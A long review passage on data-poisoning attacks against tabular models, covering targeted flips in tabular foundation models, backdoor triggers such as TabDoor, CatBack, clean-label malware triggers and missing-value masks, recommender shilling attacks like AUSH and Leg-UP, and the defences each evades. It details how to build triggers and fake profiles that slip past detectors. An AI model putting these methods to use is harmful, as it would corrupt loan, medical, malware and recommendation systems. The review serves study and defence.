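TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote. The model assigns each context row a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and counts that weight toward the row's label. When one false copy flipped a prediction, Alparslan found that it held only 31% of the weight on average, less than the majority needed to decide the vote alone, even though it matched the target exactly. The copy also increased the weight of genuine rows with the same label, which held another 45%, about four times their share without the attack.

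Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, call this joint processing and illustrate it with house prices. A model may discount a single unusually high price, but give it more weight if nearby houses were also expensive. Each price then affects how much the others count. They found this behaviour in all five tabular foundation models they tested on numerical predictions. It was much weaker in untrained copies of the same models, so it appears to come from training.

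When three copies flip the prediction, they hold 72% of the weight and can usually decide the vote on their own. Only 4% is left for the true label, so TabPFN predicts the wrong label with high confidence.

TabICL works differently. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that a simple rule reproduces most of its predictions. The rule averages the internal representations of all rows with the same label, then gives the new case the label of the nearest average. One false row among hundreds can barely move such an average. In Alparslan's measurements, the averages stayed almost where they were, but the target's representation moved. Without an attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target had the wrong label. When one altered copy flipped the prediction, about 21 of the 25 did.

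These measurements describe what changes inside the models but don't establish what causes the flip, because Alparslan did not intervene in the models' internal steps.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the attack

A lender that keeps a fifth of its loans for testing has 40,000 test loans, about eight of them from B. If the old model got all eight right and the poisoned model got them all wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.02 percentage points. That is much smaller than the chance differences between test sets of this size, which are around 0.15 points for a model that is right 90% of the time. The other brokers' loans don't reveal the attack either, because the attack removed only 38 of their combined total of almost 100,000 repaid loans.

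Testing the model separately on loans with code B may not help. If the lender sets the test loans aside after the attack, about eight of the 38 altered loans will be among them, making up roughly half of the test loans with code B. The altered loans are labeled "repaid", so a model that has learned the false pattern does well on them.

Alparslan measured this side effect by having both foundation models predict the remaining test rows with the poisoned context. Averaged over the datasets, the AUC changed by at most 0.001, regardless of how many copies the context contained. The average change did not exceed about 0.01 in any dataset. Individual attacks occasionally caused larger shifts, up to 0.089, but only in three datasets where one label is rare and a few test rows determine the AUC.

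Attacks on overall accuracy are easier to detect. When Chang and colleagues used optimisation to choose which labels to flip, accuracy on clean test data fell while the model still fit the poisoned training data well. Random flips lowered training and test accuracy at a similar rate. A growing gap between the two can therefore be a warning sign, but a few dozen altered loans are too few to produce one.

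Testing the model on the target would reveal the wrong prediction, but the model's owner does not know which case the attacker has chosen. If the target is a new applicant, the true answer also won't be known for months or years.

### From exact copies to near ones

Alparslan did not test copies with changed fields, so the experiment does not show how quickly the effect fades as a false record differs more from the target. Such near copies would also get past the check for exact duplicates.

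In a random forest, the effect could disappear abruptly. A near copy lands in the target's leaf, and works as well as an exact copy, unless a split on a changed field separates them. It then lands in a different leaf and has no direct effect on the target in that tree. The result depends on which fields the attacker changed and how often the trees split on them, so a simple count of changed fields would not predict it.

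Researchers usually measure a record's influence by training a model with and without it and comparing the error on one test case, or by estimating that difference without retraining. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) reports that records more similar to the test case have more influence, but that this similarity is not the same as distance between the input values.

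The same problem appears in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), where a logistic regression model distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Closeness between images was a poor guide to influence, and many training images increased the error on a test image with the same label. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), which also studies images, calculates its "poisoning distance" from the model's internal numbers instead of the records. For the same target, success rates varied considerably with the label the attacker wanted.

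Distance also only partly explains a row's weight in foundation models. Biloš and colleagues found that, in an earlier version of TabPFN, distance from the new case in the model's internal representation accounted for about 48% of the variation in the rows' weights, so two rows at the same distance can have very different weights.

*When, Where, How* (2026) provides more direct evidence on rows that are near a case but not identical to it. For each prediction, the experiment added 50 nearby rows to TabICL's context, using only rows whose labels the model could predict with at least 90% confidence. These rows improved Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, by 0.020 to 0.034 when they had their true labels, but brought no improvement when they had TabICL's predicted labels, of which 6% to 7% were wrong on average.

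The two versions differ only in the wrong labels, so a few false labels among nearby rows cancelled the benefit of all 50. But these were the model's own mistakes, spread over many cases, and nobody had placed them to flip a particular prediction. Distant rows also mattered, since kappa fell by 0.04 to 0.05 when TabICL received only the 25 labelled rows nearest to each case. Evidence from much of the table can therefore offset a false record near the target, even in a model that gives similar rows more weight.

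## Triggers hidden in a few fields

An attacker who targets a single case has to poison the data again for the next one, but a trigger can be reused. The attacker sets the same few fields to the same values in a number of genuine training records that all carry the label the attacker wants. Later, the attacker can put those values into any record they want to receive that label.

Let S be the set of trigger fields and vⱼ the attacker's value for field j. Adding the trigger to a record x produces a record T(x) with

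T(x)ⱼ = vⱼ if j is in S, and T(x)ⱼ = xⱼ otherwise.

Let F be the model that the owner would have trained on clean data, F* the poisoned model and t the label the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor then satisfies two conditions:

F*(x) = F(x) for every record x without the trigger,

F*(T(x)) = t for every record x.

Researchers check whether accuracy on ordinary test records stays the same and measure the share of triggered records that receive the label t, called the attack success rate. This rate can be high even without poisoning. For example, if the trigger includes a very high income, a clean model may also approve most loan applications that contain it.

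### One to three numerical fields

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) describe TabDoor, an attack that uses triggers of one to three numerical fields. They tested it on three neural networks for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and four public datasets about forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy, each with at least 100,000 records. The attacker has the training data but doesn't know the model. In the basic version, the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned records to the target label t.

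The first trigger was a value in a single field, set above the highest value in the data by 10% of the field's range. If incomes ran from 0 to 200,000, the trigger would be an income of 220,000. When the attacker poisoned 3% of the training records, even the least suitable field gave a success rate of about 100% in all but one case. At lower poisoning rates the choice of field mattered a great deal, and some fields needed at least twenty times as many poisoned records as others.

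A field's importance to the model did not reliably predict how well it worked as a trigger. Pleiter and colleagues estimated importance by averaging the scores of five models trained on clean data. More important fields made better triggers in the particle data and in an artificial dataset whose fields differed only in importance. In the loan data, less important fields often worked better for two of the models, and the other two datasets showed no clear pattern.

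Fields also made good triggers when most of their values lay in a narrow band, and poor ones when their values were evenly spread. This may be because a value beyond the range is much further from the typical record when most values lie close together.

Adding a second or third field to the trigger slightly reduced the number of poisoned records needed, but the benefit faded once the attacker poisoned more than 0.5% of the records.

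A value above the highest in the column is easy to find, so Pleiter and colleagues also tried triggers within the normal range. They used the three most important fields and set each to its minimum, maximum, mean, median or most common value. The minimum worked best. In nearly all cases it reached about 100% success with 0.4% or less of the records poisoned. The most common value and the median needed up to 3% in most cases, and the mean did worst. In the lender's table of 200,000 loans, 0.4% is 800 altered records and 3% is 6,000.

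Pleiter and colleagues still chose the most common values for their main in-range attack because they expected these to attract the least attention. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The attack was less successful only against SAINT on the astronomy data, where it succeeded 90% of the time on average at the 3% rate. On the particle data, a high success rate is weak evidence that the poisoning worked, because the trigger values led even a clean model to predict the attacker's label in most cases.

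### Rare combinations of common values

Three ordinary values can form a trigger because the model learns from their combination, while many data checks cover only one column at a time. Suppose an attacker wants to mark 200 of the lender's loans. If the attacker used a rare loan purpose that occurs in only 25 genuine loans, it would then occur in 225, and a check that compares column frequencies with last month's table would show the ninefold increase.

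The attacker could instead choose three values from different fields, each of which occurs in 10,000 loans, or 5% of the table. If the fields are independent, all three occur together in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 200,000 = 25 loans.

Marking 200 more loans raises the count of each value by at most 2%, from 10,000 to 10,200. The combination still becomes nine times as frequent, but only someone who counts that combination would notice. Twenty fields form 1,140 groups of three, so with ten possible values per field, there are more than a million combinations to count. Many of their counts will change from month to month by chance.

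Of the 225 loans with the combination, at least 200 carry the attacker's label, a strong pattern for any model that can consider fields jointly. A decision tree can isolate these loans with three splits. Naive Bayes can't learn the combination because it weighs each field separately. If 200 repaid loans join 10,000 evenly split between default and repayment, the log ratio of each value moves by only about 0.04.

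The combination must be rare as well as inconspicuous. Genuine loans with the same three values and a different label would weaken the association, and if the model learned it anyway, it would misclassify ordinary customers who matched. Pleiter and colleagues checked that no clean record contained their combination. Many fields in real tables are linked, so the attacker has to count how often the values occur together instead of multiplying their individual frequencies.

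### Malware triggers with true labels

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can't change labels, so the trigger has to go into records that already have the label t. The model then learns the trigger less readily, because the other fields already predict the label. Pleiter and colleagues measured the difference with one-field triggers outside the normal range. On the forest data, the attack on TabNet required 37 poisoned records when the attacker changed the labels and 121 when the labels stayed true. On the particle and loan data, the clean-label attack required about twice the poisoning rate of the attack with changed labels. Against SAINT, the clean-label attack did not work well on the two datasets with more than two labels.

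*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a platform where security companies get training data. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs as harmless. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware, and a detector trained on the programs classifies it as harmless.

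To choose the trigger, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from its individual features. They added up the contributions over many programs to find the features with the most influence, then chose a value for each that occurs in real harmless programs.

The main dataset describes Windows programs by 2,351 features and has 600,000 labelled programs for training, half of them malicious. The attacks targeted LightGBM, a model that combines many small decision trees. In the best attack, 6,000 harmless programs (1% of the training set) carried a trigger of 8 features. The poisoned model recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious programs that carried the trigger, while the clean model had recognised all of them. With 1,500 poisoned programs, the detection rate was still below 50%. Accuracy on clean programs fell by less than 0.1% on average.

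A neural network was harder to attack and needed a larger trigger. At the same 1% poisoning rate, it detected about 5% of malware with a 32-feature trigger and 0.75% with a 128-feature trigger.

These results are for an attacker who can set every feature freely. Severi and colleagues could do this for only 17 features in real Windows files. Most of the others are hashed counts, which are very difficult to set to a particular value by editing the file. Some also depend on each other, such as the total number of sections and the number of writable ones. They built a tool to edit the 17 features and tested it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. The tool failed on some files, mostly because they were already larger than the trigger allowed. Every harmless program it could edit kept its label, and 61% to 66% of the edited malware still worked.

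Severi and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the values. Two of their strategies choose each value separately, so the values may never occur together in a real program. A third starts with a feature value that is common in harmless programs and that pushes the model towards classifying a program as harmless. It then chooses each further value using only the harmless programs that have all the values chosen so far. The finished trigger therefore already exists in genuine harmless programs, often hundreds or thousands of them.

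The table shows the results for LightGBM when the attacker could use only the 17 editable features and poisoned 6,000 programs. The last column refers to an isolation forest, an outlier detector that flags records which a few random splits can separate from the rest.

| How the attacker chose the values | Triggered malware still detected | Poisoned programs found |
|---|---|---|
| Rare values, chosen separately | 59% | 6,000 |
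| Common values, chosen separately | 56% | 6,000 |
| Values that occur together in harmless programs | 83% | 204 |

Common values alone did not hide the poisoned programs from this detector, which examines several features at once and can flag unusual combinations. Choosing values that actually occur together did hide them, but it made the attack much weaker, and only 17% of malware with the trigger got through. Severi and colleagues had also given the detector an advantage that a defender may not have by limiting it to the 32 most important features. When it used all 2,351, it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs.

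The attack also worked on other file types. In a set of PDF files, a 30-feature trigger at a 1.5% poisoning rate reduced detection of triggered malware to 21%. In the Android dataset that Suciu and colleagues had used for StingRay, a 30-feature trigger at a 2% rate reduced detection to 43%. The attacker only added entries to the Android apps' manifests, so the apps kept working.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) describes the same trade-off between rare values, which give a stronger signal, and values typical of harmless programs, which disguise the trigger better.

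*RAMP* (2026) focuses on the base records. It cites earlier studies that found a clean-label backdoor works better in harmless programs that resemble malware or are hard for the model to learn. This is plausibly because the other features of such a program point towards malware, so the trigger becomes the model's best evidence for the harmless label.

### Missing values as a trigger

A trigger can also be a pattern of missing values. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, tested this on hospital records, where values are often missing because staff have no time to measure everything. Their models use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Each record is a grid with one cell per hour for each of 17 clinical variables, such as blood pressure.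 On average, 57% of the 816 cells (48 × 17) are empty.

Before training, software fills each empty cell with the patient's last known value or, if there is none, with a standard value. It also creates a mask, a grid of the same size with a 1 for every measured cell and a 0 for every filled one. The model receives both grids because the mask makes its predictions more accurate.

The attacker chooses one mask as the trigger and edits the raw records to match it. If the trigger mask has a 0 where the patient has a measurement, the attacker deletes the measurement. If it has a 1 where a measurement is missing, the attacker enters the value that the software would have filled in. The attacker also reverses the label, for example from "survived" to "died". To keep the trigger from looking random, Joe and colleagues generated it with a neural network trained on the masks of real patients.

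The attack succeeded 98% of the time against a linear model when 0.4% of the training records were poisoned. An earlier attack, which made small changes to the measured values, needed 3% for the same result. The new trigger is probably easier to learn because it is identical in every poisoned record. Joe and colleagues judged how natural the masks looked by calculating how similar they were to real ones, so it is still unknown whether a clinician would notice anything.

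They also tried to limit the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only these patients' records, the trigger affected lighter patients too. The restriction worked better when they also added the trigger to lighter patients' records without changing the labels. This trained the model to respond to the trigger only when the patient's weight was also high.

Replacing an entire mask can change far more than a few fields. If the trigger mask and a patient's own mask were unrelated and each had 57% empty cells, they would differ in about 400 of the 816 cells (49%). The real number is probably lower, because patients tend to have similar gaps.

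In a table with one row per customer, the same idea could need only two or three changes. A lender's application form might have optional fields for a second phone number, a previous address and an employer's postcode, and an unusual pattern of blanks could act as the trigger. Each blank is valid, and an applicant can produce the pattern without lying. But the model must be able to tell a blank from a filled value. Joe and colleagues note that their attack is difficult to carry out if the developers leave out the mask, which marks the missing values.

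### CatBack and shifts across the whole record

TabDoor uses only numerical fields, although many of the fields an attacker can change, such as a broker code or a loan purpose, are categories. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, remove this restriction by turning each category into a number according to its frequency:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records with the category, and c_max is the number with the most common category in the same field. The most common category becomes 0, and one that occurs once becomes 1. If the lender's largest broker had 40,001 loans, broker B with its 42 loans would become 0.999. Categories with the same frequency receive slightly different numbers so that the attacker can convert the numbers back to categories.

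With every field now a number, the attacker can calculate a single shift δ for the whole table. Adding δ to a record and cutting off anything outside the range of its column produces the altered record x′. The attacker trains a surrogate model and adjusts δ step by step to minimise

−log p(t | x′) + β‖x′ − m‖₁ + λ‖x′ − m‖₂²,

averaged over records that don't have the label t. The first term is small when the surrogate gives x′ a high probability of having the label t. The other two measure the distance between x′ and m, the list of the most common values in all columns, so they favour records with ordinary values. The attacker then applies δ to a random share of the training records, sets their labels to t and converts the numbers back into categories.

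The shift is the same for all records, but it produces different values. Adding 5,000 to an income gives 35,000 in one record and 65,000 in another, so the defender can't search for one repeated value.

CatBack is a borderline case of altering a few fields, because its formula doesn't limit how many fields can change. Tajalli and colleagues intend the penalty terms to keep the number of changes low, but the terms measure distance from the most common values, not from the original record. Changing a field to a common value can therefore lower the penalty even if the field didn't need to change. To use the trigger later, the attacker also has to make the same shift in a new record, which may be impossible if that means changing a credit score or another value that comes from an outside source.

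Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack on five datasets about incomes, bank marketing, forests, card fraud and particle physics. They attacked XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, and the three networks from the TabDoor study. Poisoning 1% of the records usually gave a success rate above 90%, and often close to 100%. XGBoost was as vulnerable as the networks, although the attacker had calculated the shift on TabNet.

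They also ran TabDoor with the most common values in three fields. On the three larger datasets, both attacks succeeded almost every time. The table gives the success rates on the two smaller ones at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Dataset and attack | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, TabDoor | 15% | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| Incomes, CatBack | 99.6% | 93% | 97% | 99.5% |
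| Bank marketing, TabDoor | 29% | 78% | 24% | 99% |
| Bank marketing, CatBack | 99.9% | 100% | 88% | 97% |

TabDoor's near-perfect results in the original study therefore don't extend to every table. This may be because the income data have only five numerical fields, so their most common values may often occur together in genuine records with other labels. The trigger would then be a common combination, which is hard for the model to associate with a single label.

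CatBack also worked on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service that prepares data and trains models automatically. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the success rate was between 97% and 100% on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning about the data. The attack is less effective on small tables when the attacker has only part of the data. With access to 10% of the records, the success rate fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank marketing data, depending on the model, but stayed above 99% on the three larger datasets.

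### Searching the trained model for a backdoor

An owner who finds nothing suspicious in the records can still examine the model. Spectral Signatures, a method from image recognition, runs the training records through the model and saves its internal activations. It then finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the records that lie furthest along it. Pleiter and colleagues found that it separated most TabDoor records from clean ones in TabNet. The separation was less clear for in-range triggers on the forest data, and the two groups overlapped on the particle data.

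A small change to the attack made the defence much less useful. The attacker used the most common values among records with the label t instead of those in the whole table, so the poisoned records resembled genuine ones with that label. On the forest data they still stood out somewhat, but so did some clean records with a different label, which would lead a defender to suspect the wrong group.

Spectral Signatures failed against CatBack in more than 75% of cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues chose settings that favoured the defender and assumed the defender knew the poisoning rate. The defence worked best on the bank marketing data. Two common outlier detectors, applied directly to the records, also failed to find the poisoned ones.

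Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger without using the training data. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign this label to all records. A backdoor should make one label unusually easy to reach. The method compares the size of each label's change with the median and reports an anomaly if the score exceeds 2:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median).

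All of CatBack's Neural Cleanse scores were below 2, which Tajalli and colleagues count as a complete failure of the defence. But four of their five datasets have only two labels. With two labels, the two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median, so the score is 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Eleven of the twelve poisoned models with two labels scored almost exactly this value. Pleiter and colleagues had already pointed out that Neural Cleanse doesn't work with two labels.

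Only the forest data, which have seven labels, provide a meaningful test of Neural Cleanse. The three poisoned models scored 0.003, 0.005 and 1.5, so Neural Cleanse missed their backdoors. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between a model's internal activations, also missed CatBack in every test. Its results on the two-label datasets may have the same weakness, since most of the scores are −0.39, the natural logarithm of 0.67.

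Searching for triggers is also difficult in tables because a single field can legitimately decide a prediction, which a single pixel in an image rarely does. Pleiter and colleagues tried every plausible value of a field and looked for values that pushed all predictions towards one label. In the forest data, high elevations did this even in a clean model, because elevation largely determines which trees grow in a place. A lender would have the same problem with credit scores, which can properly decide a loan application on their own.

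Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding it. The defender deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then retrains the model on clean records. This worked against a one-field TabDoor trigger in FT-Transformer, where the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 4% and the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. Pleiter and colleagues had to delete about half of the neurons in the affected layers, and they could tell when to stop only because they knew the trigger.

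After pruning, CatBack's success rate in FT-Transformer was below 1% on the card fraud data and about 25% on the income and bank marketing data, but 64% on the particle data and 99% on the forest data. In SAINT, it stayed between 65% and nearly 100% on all five datasets.

Retraining on newer data may also help. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in customer behaviour by shifting a quarter of the columns in some of the training records, then retrained the models. The attack's success rate fell to 19% on the income data and 24% on the forest data in TabNet, but stayed above 90% in SAINT.

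Inspecting or pruning the network does little when the backdoor is not in its weights. Nassiri and colleagues attacked two tabular foundation models in which the trigger exists only in the labelled rows, so replacing those rows with clean ones removes the backdoor completely. Wrong labels alone were far less effective than the trigger. Both models kept more than 99% accuracy after labels were flipped at a rate of 10%.

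## Fake user profiles grown from real ones

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, train on tables that any customer can add to by opening an account. Each record holds one user's ratings, with one field per item, and most fields are empty. MovieLens 100K, a film dataset common in this research, has 100,000 ratings from 943 users on 1,682 films, so about 94% of the fields are blank.

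These tables have no separate label. The system predicts a user's missing ratings from the ratings that user and others have given, so the same rating can be a feature in one prediction and the label in another. The usual method, collaborative filtering, relies on people with similar tastes liking similar items.

In a shilling attack, the attacker adds fake users to promote an item (a push attack) or to bury it (a nuke attack). The attack therefore targets a column of the table rather than a particular case. Studies mostly test push attacks, since replacing the highest rating with the lowest turns a push attack into a nuke attack.

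An account that rated only the target would resemble no real user and have little influence. Fake users therefore also rate filler items, which make them look like ordinary customers. In some attacks, all the fake users also rate the same selected items, which link the target to a particular audience, such as fans of a competing film.

### Random and average attacks

In the older attacks, the attacker invents a profile from scratch. In a random attack, they pick filler items at random and draw each item's rating from a bell curve with the mean and spread of all ratings in the system. An average attack uses a separate curve for each item, so a well-liked item tends to get a high rating. In both attacks, the attacker gives the target item the highest rating.

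Each of these ratings is plausible on its own, but together they show no personal taste. People who have rated one horror film have often rated others, whereas randomly chosen films are scattered across the catalogue. Fifty profiles made this way differ from one another only by chance.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, measured how far fake users departed from real ones. For every film in MovieLens, they compared the share of real users who gave it each rating, or no rating, with the share of fake users who did the same. The average difference was 0.057 for the random attack, 0.055 for the average attack and 0.012 for their own attack, AUSH. AUSH's smaller difference follows partly from its design, because it copies most of its ratings from real users.

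### How AUSH fills in a template

AUSH builds each fake profile in four steps:

1. The attacker picks a real user at random as the template, or base record, from those with enough ratings to fill a profile.
2. The attacker keeps a random sample of the template's ratings unchanged and drops the rest. In MovieLens, the sample contains 90 ratings.
3. A neural network called the generator reads the sample and produces ratings for the selected items. In MovieLens, these are three films from the target's category that users rate especially often.
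4. The attacker gives the target the highest rating.

StingRay used hand-made rules to choose which fields to change, whereas AUSH trains a network, the generator, to choose which values to add. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and fake profiles and estimates the probability that each is real. The networks take turns learning, the discriminator to tell the profiles apart and the generator to produce ratings that make this harder.

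The generator also has two other goals. For each selected film, it tries to keep its rating r close to the template user's own rating a, and also close to the maximum of 5. These goals add the following terms to its training loss:

(r − a)² + (5 − r)².

If the template user gave the film two stars, the sum is smallest at r = 3.5, so these terms alone would produce a compromise between that user's taste and the attacker's interest. The second term makes the fake users resemble fans of the selected films, which makes those fans more likely to see the target. For some films the template user never rated, a counts as 0.

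The networks set only three of the 94 ratings in a MovieLens profile, so the profile looks real mostly because the rest are copied from a real one. The discriminator is meant to make fake profiles harder to detect, and it did not make the attack stronger. When Lin and colleagues removed it in one test, the target item appeared in the top ten recommendations of 18% of users, compared with 17% with the discriminator in place.

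### How much of the template is left

Lin and colleagues matched the number of filler items to the average number of ratings per user, so the share of copied ratings depends on that average.

| Dataset | Ratings per fake user | Copied | Generated | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K (films) | 94 | 90 | 3 | 1 |
| FilmTrust (films) | 38 | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon Automotive (car products) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

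In MovieLens, 96% of a fake user's ratings come unchanged from one real person, the template user. But the attacker also drops some of the template user's ratings, and each dropped rating counts as a changed field. If the template user had rated 150 films, the attacker would drop 60 ratings and change at most four others, so up to 64 of 1,682 fields would differ, or 4%. With 400 rated films, up to 314 fields would differ, or 19%.

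A fake profile based on a moderately active film fan is therefore an altered record under the definition, if blanks count as values, while one based on a very active fan is closer to an excerpt. In the car products data, the attacker supplies a third of a fake profile's ratings, so it makes little sense to call the profile almost entirely true.

Dropping a rating doesn't create a false statement, since many people have seen films they never rated. The attacker also inserts the profile as a new record, so the real profile used as the template remains in the table.

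### What Leg-UP changes

Leg-UP, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) present in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, also starts from real users. It keeps the items they rated but generates new ratings for all of them, so a Leg-UP profile is not an altered record in the strict sense.

*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called GOAT. It takes most of a fake profile's items from a template, adds others if the template has too few suitable ones, and generates all the ratings.

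AUSH produces decimal numbers and rounds them to whole stars after training, which can undo part of what the generator has learned. Leg-UP also includes this conversion in training and learns separate thresholds for each fake user, so a preference of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 can become five stars from a generous user and four from a picky one.

The other change is a surrogate recommender, which trains on the real and fake ratings together. AUSH's generator never measures whether the target rises in the rankings, while Leg-UP's generator minimises

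−Σᵤ log ( exp(sᵤₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵤⱼ) ).

Here sᵤⱼ is the rating that the surrogate predicts for real user u and item j, and t is the target. The sum is small if the surrogate predicts higher ratings for the target than for other items.

Leg-UP also has a discriminator, which weakens the attack but makes it harder to detect. Against one recommender, the target reached 65% of users with the discriminator and 84% without it. A detector found 36% of the fake users when the discriminator was used and 46% when it was not.

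### Effect on the target item

Both studies added 50 fake users to each dataset, which is about 5% of the number of real users in MovieLens. They then retrained the recommender and counted how many users had the target in their top ten. The table shows the average results for five randomly chosen films in MovieLens. The Leg-UP figures come from the later study, which did not test one of the models.

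| Recommender | Random attack | Average attack | AUSH | Leg-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF (matrix factorisation) | 10% | 18% | 18% | 25% |
| NNMF (neural matrix factorisation) | 4% | 11% | 17% | not tested |
| Autoencoder that reads users' ratings | 0.6% | 2% | 20% | 65% |
| Autoencoder that reads items' ratings | 9% | 10% | 10% | 1.5% |

AUSH did much better than the older attacks against one recommender and no better than the average attack against two others. Leg-UP was usually stronger than AUSH, but almost failed against the last model. In a comparison that did not include AUSH, covering seven datasets and six recommenders, Leg-UP had the best result in 30 of 42 combinations. The segment attack, an old method that gives selected items the highest rating and filler items the lowest, came first in eight.

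Unpopular items were easier to promote. When the target film had at most one genuine rating, AUSH got it into the top ten for 24% to 51% of users, depending on the recommender.

Wu and colleagues independently tested AUSH on Douban, a Chinese film dataset with 2,848 users. Against one recommender, AUSH had no effect with 1% as many fake users as real ones. At 3%, it reached 0.2% of users, slightly less than the average attack. At 5%, or about 142 accounts, it reached 18%, compared with 1% for the average attack.

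Adding more fake users sometimes made AUSH less effective. Wu and colleagues think this happens because the copied ratings also promote the filler items, which then compete with the target for places in the top ten. If so, the copied ratings that hide the attack also weaken it.

Later results for AUSH are much weaker. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, reran it on MovieLens with unpopular target films. The target reached about 1% of users, compared with 0.4% for the random attack and 0.2% without any attack. These recommenders learn from whether a user interacted with an item, not how many stars they gave it, so the copied rating values no longer help, which may explain part of the difference. The 2020 and 2022 percentages therefore describe particular recommenders and shouldn't serve as estimates for a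 current service.

### Single profiles and an old detector

The AUSH and Leg-UP studies used a 2015 detector that spreads suspicion between users and the items they rate. In MovieLens, it found about nine of the 50 fake AUSH users (18%), and roughly six out of seven accounts it flagged were genuine. It found 36% of the fake Leg-UP users, so the stronger attack was also easier to detect there. In the car products data, it found 7% of the AUSH users and 2% of the Leg-UP users, but it also performed poorly on most of the older attacks, probably because a handful of ratings reveals little about a user.

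In MovieLens, the same detector caught most profiles from older attacks. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a larger film dataset, this type of detector caught 93% of random-attack users and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine ones. With 6,040 genuine users and 60 fake ones, that is 56 correct alarms and 96 false ones.

### Signs of a coordinated group

Copying real users does not hide that all the fake users rate the same item. A film in MovieLens has 59 ratings on average, so 50 new ones nearly double the total, and a film with one rating goes up to 51. The items that AUSH promotes most easily are therefore also those where a sudden increase is most visible.

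All 50 AUSH profiles include the same three selected films as well as the target, which gives them a second feature in common. AUSH chooses popular films, so many genuine users have rated them too, but few are likely to have also rated an obscure target. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the selected items could reveal the attacker's goal.

Timing can also reveal fake profiles. Neither AUSH nor Leg-UP generates dates for its ratings, so the attacker has to decide when each account opens and when it posts each rating. Fifty new accounts that praise the same film within a week are suspicious even if each has a convincing history. The attacker can spread them over a year, at about one a week, but must then wait for the effect. Even one new five-star rating a week is unusual for a film that hardly anyone rates.

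Group detectors look for such patterns, with mixed success so far. Li and colleagues tested GAGE, which represents users as points in a network and searches for clusters, and DGA-MFCA, which also checks whether users rate in step with each other. In the larger film dataset, GAGE found all the fake users from one attack and none from three others, while wrongly flagging 19% to 28% of genuine users. DGA-MFCA found 10% to 100% of the fake users, depending on the attack. These results do not justify blocking accounts automatically.

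Small groups of fake users are harder to detect. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one of three detectors missed the fake users from every attack on Douban when they made up 1% of users. Detection generally improved as their number grew. This is a problem for an attacker whose method needs several times as many accounts to affect that dataset.

### Overlap with the template user

The template user's record can expose an AUSH profile directly. At least 90 of the fake user's 94 ratings match the template's in both film and number of stars. Two unrelated people would practically never agree on that many. A platform can measure this overlap as

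identical ratings / ratings in the smaller profile,

which gives at least 96% here, no matter how many ratings the attacker dropped.

Cosine similarity, a common alternative, is less reliable because it depends on the size of the template. When it is based only on which films two users have rated, it equals the number of shared films divided by the square root of the product of the two profile sizes. If a fake user has 94 ratings and shares 90 films with a template of 150 ratings, the similarity is 90 / √(94 × 150), or about 0.76. With a template of 400, it falls to 0.46, although the fake user has copied just as much. Leg-UP users share few exact ratings with their templates, so a check against them has to compare which films were rated.

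The closest published check is the first stage of SemanticShield, a detector by Li and colleagues. It flags users who are too similar to any other user and users who rate many unpopular items. The similarity test can flag the template user along with the copy, so the platform needs further evidence, such as the age of the accounts, to identify the copy.

SemanticShield's second stage is a language model that reads the titles and descriptions of the items a flagged user has rated and judges whether a real person would have chosen them. In tests on films, news and clothing, the detector found 97% to 100% of GOAT users, although it had not been trained on that attack, and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of genuine users. This suggests that taking items from real users does not by itself protect a fake profile from detection. But Li and colleagues did not test AUSH or Leg-UP. An AUSH profile in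 MovieLens gives the language model fewer implausible choices to detect, because a real person chose at least 90 of the 94 films.

*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) extends Leg-UP to recommenders that use information besides ratings. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) generates varied fake users with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. AGAS, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, coordinates fake users as a group and adapts to the platform's reactions. Five detectors, which did not include SemanticShield, found only about a third of its accounts in MovieLens.

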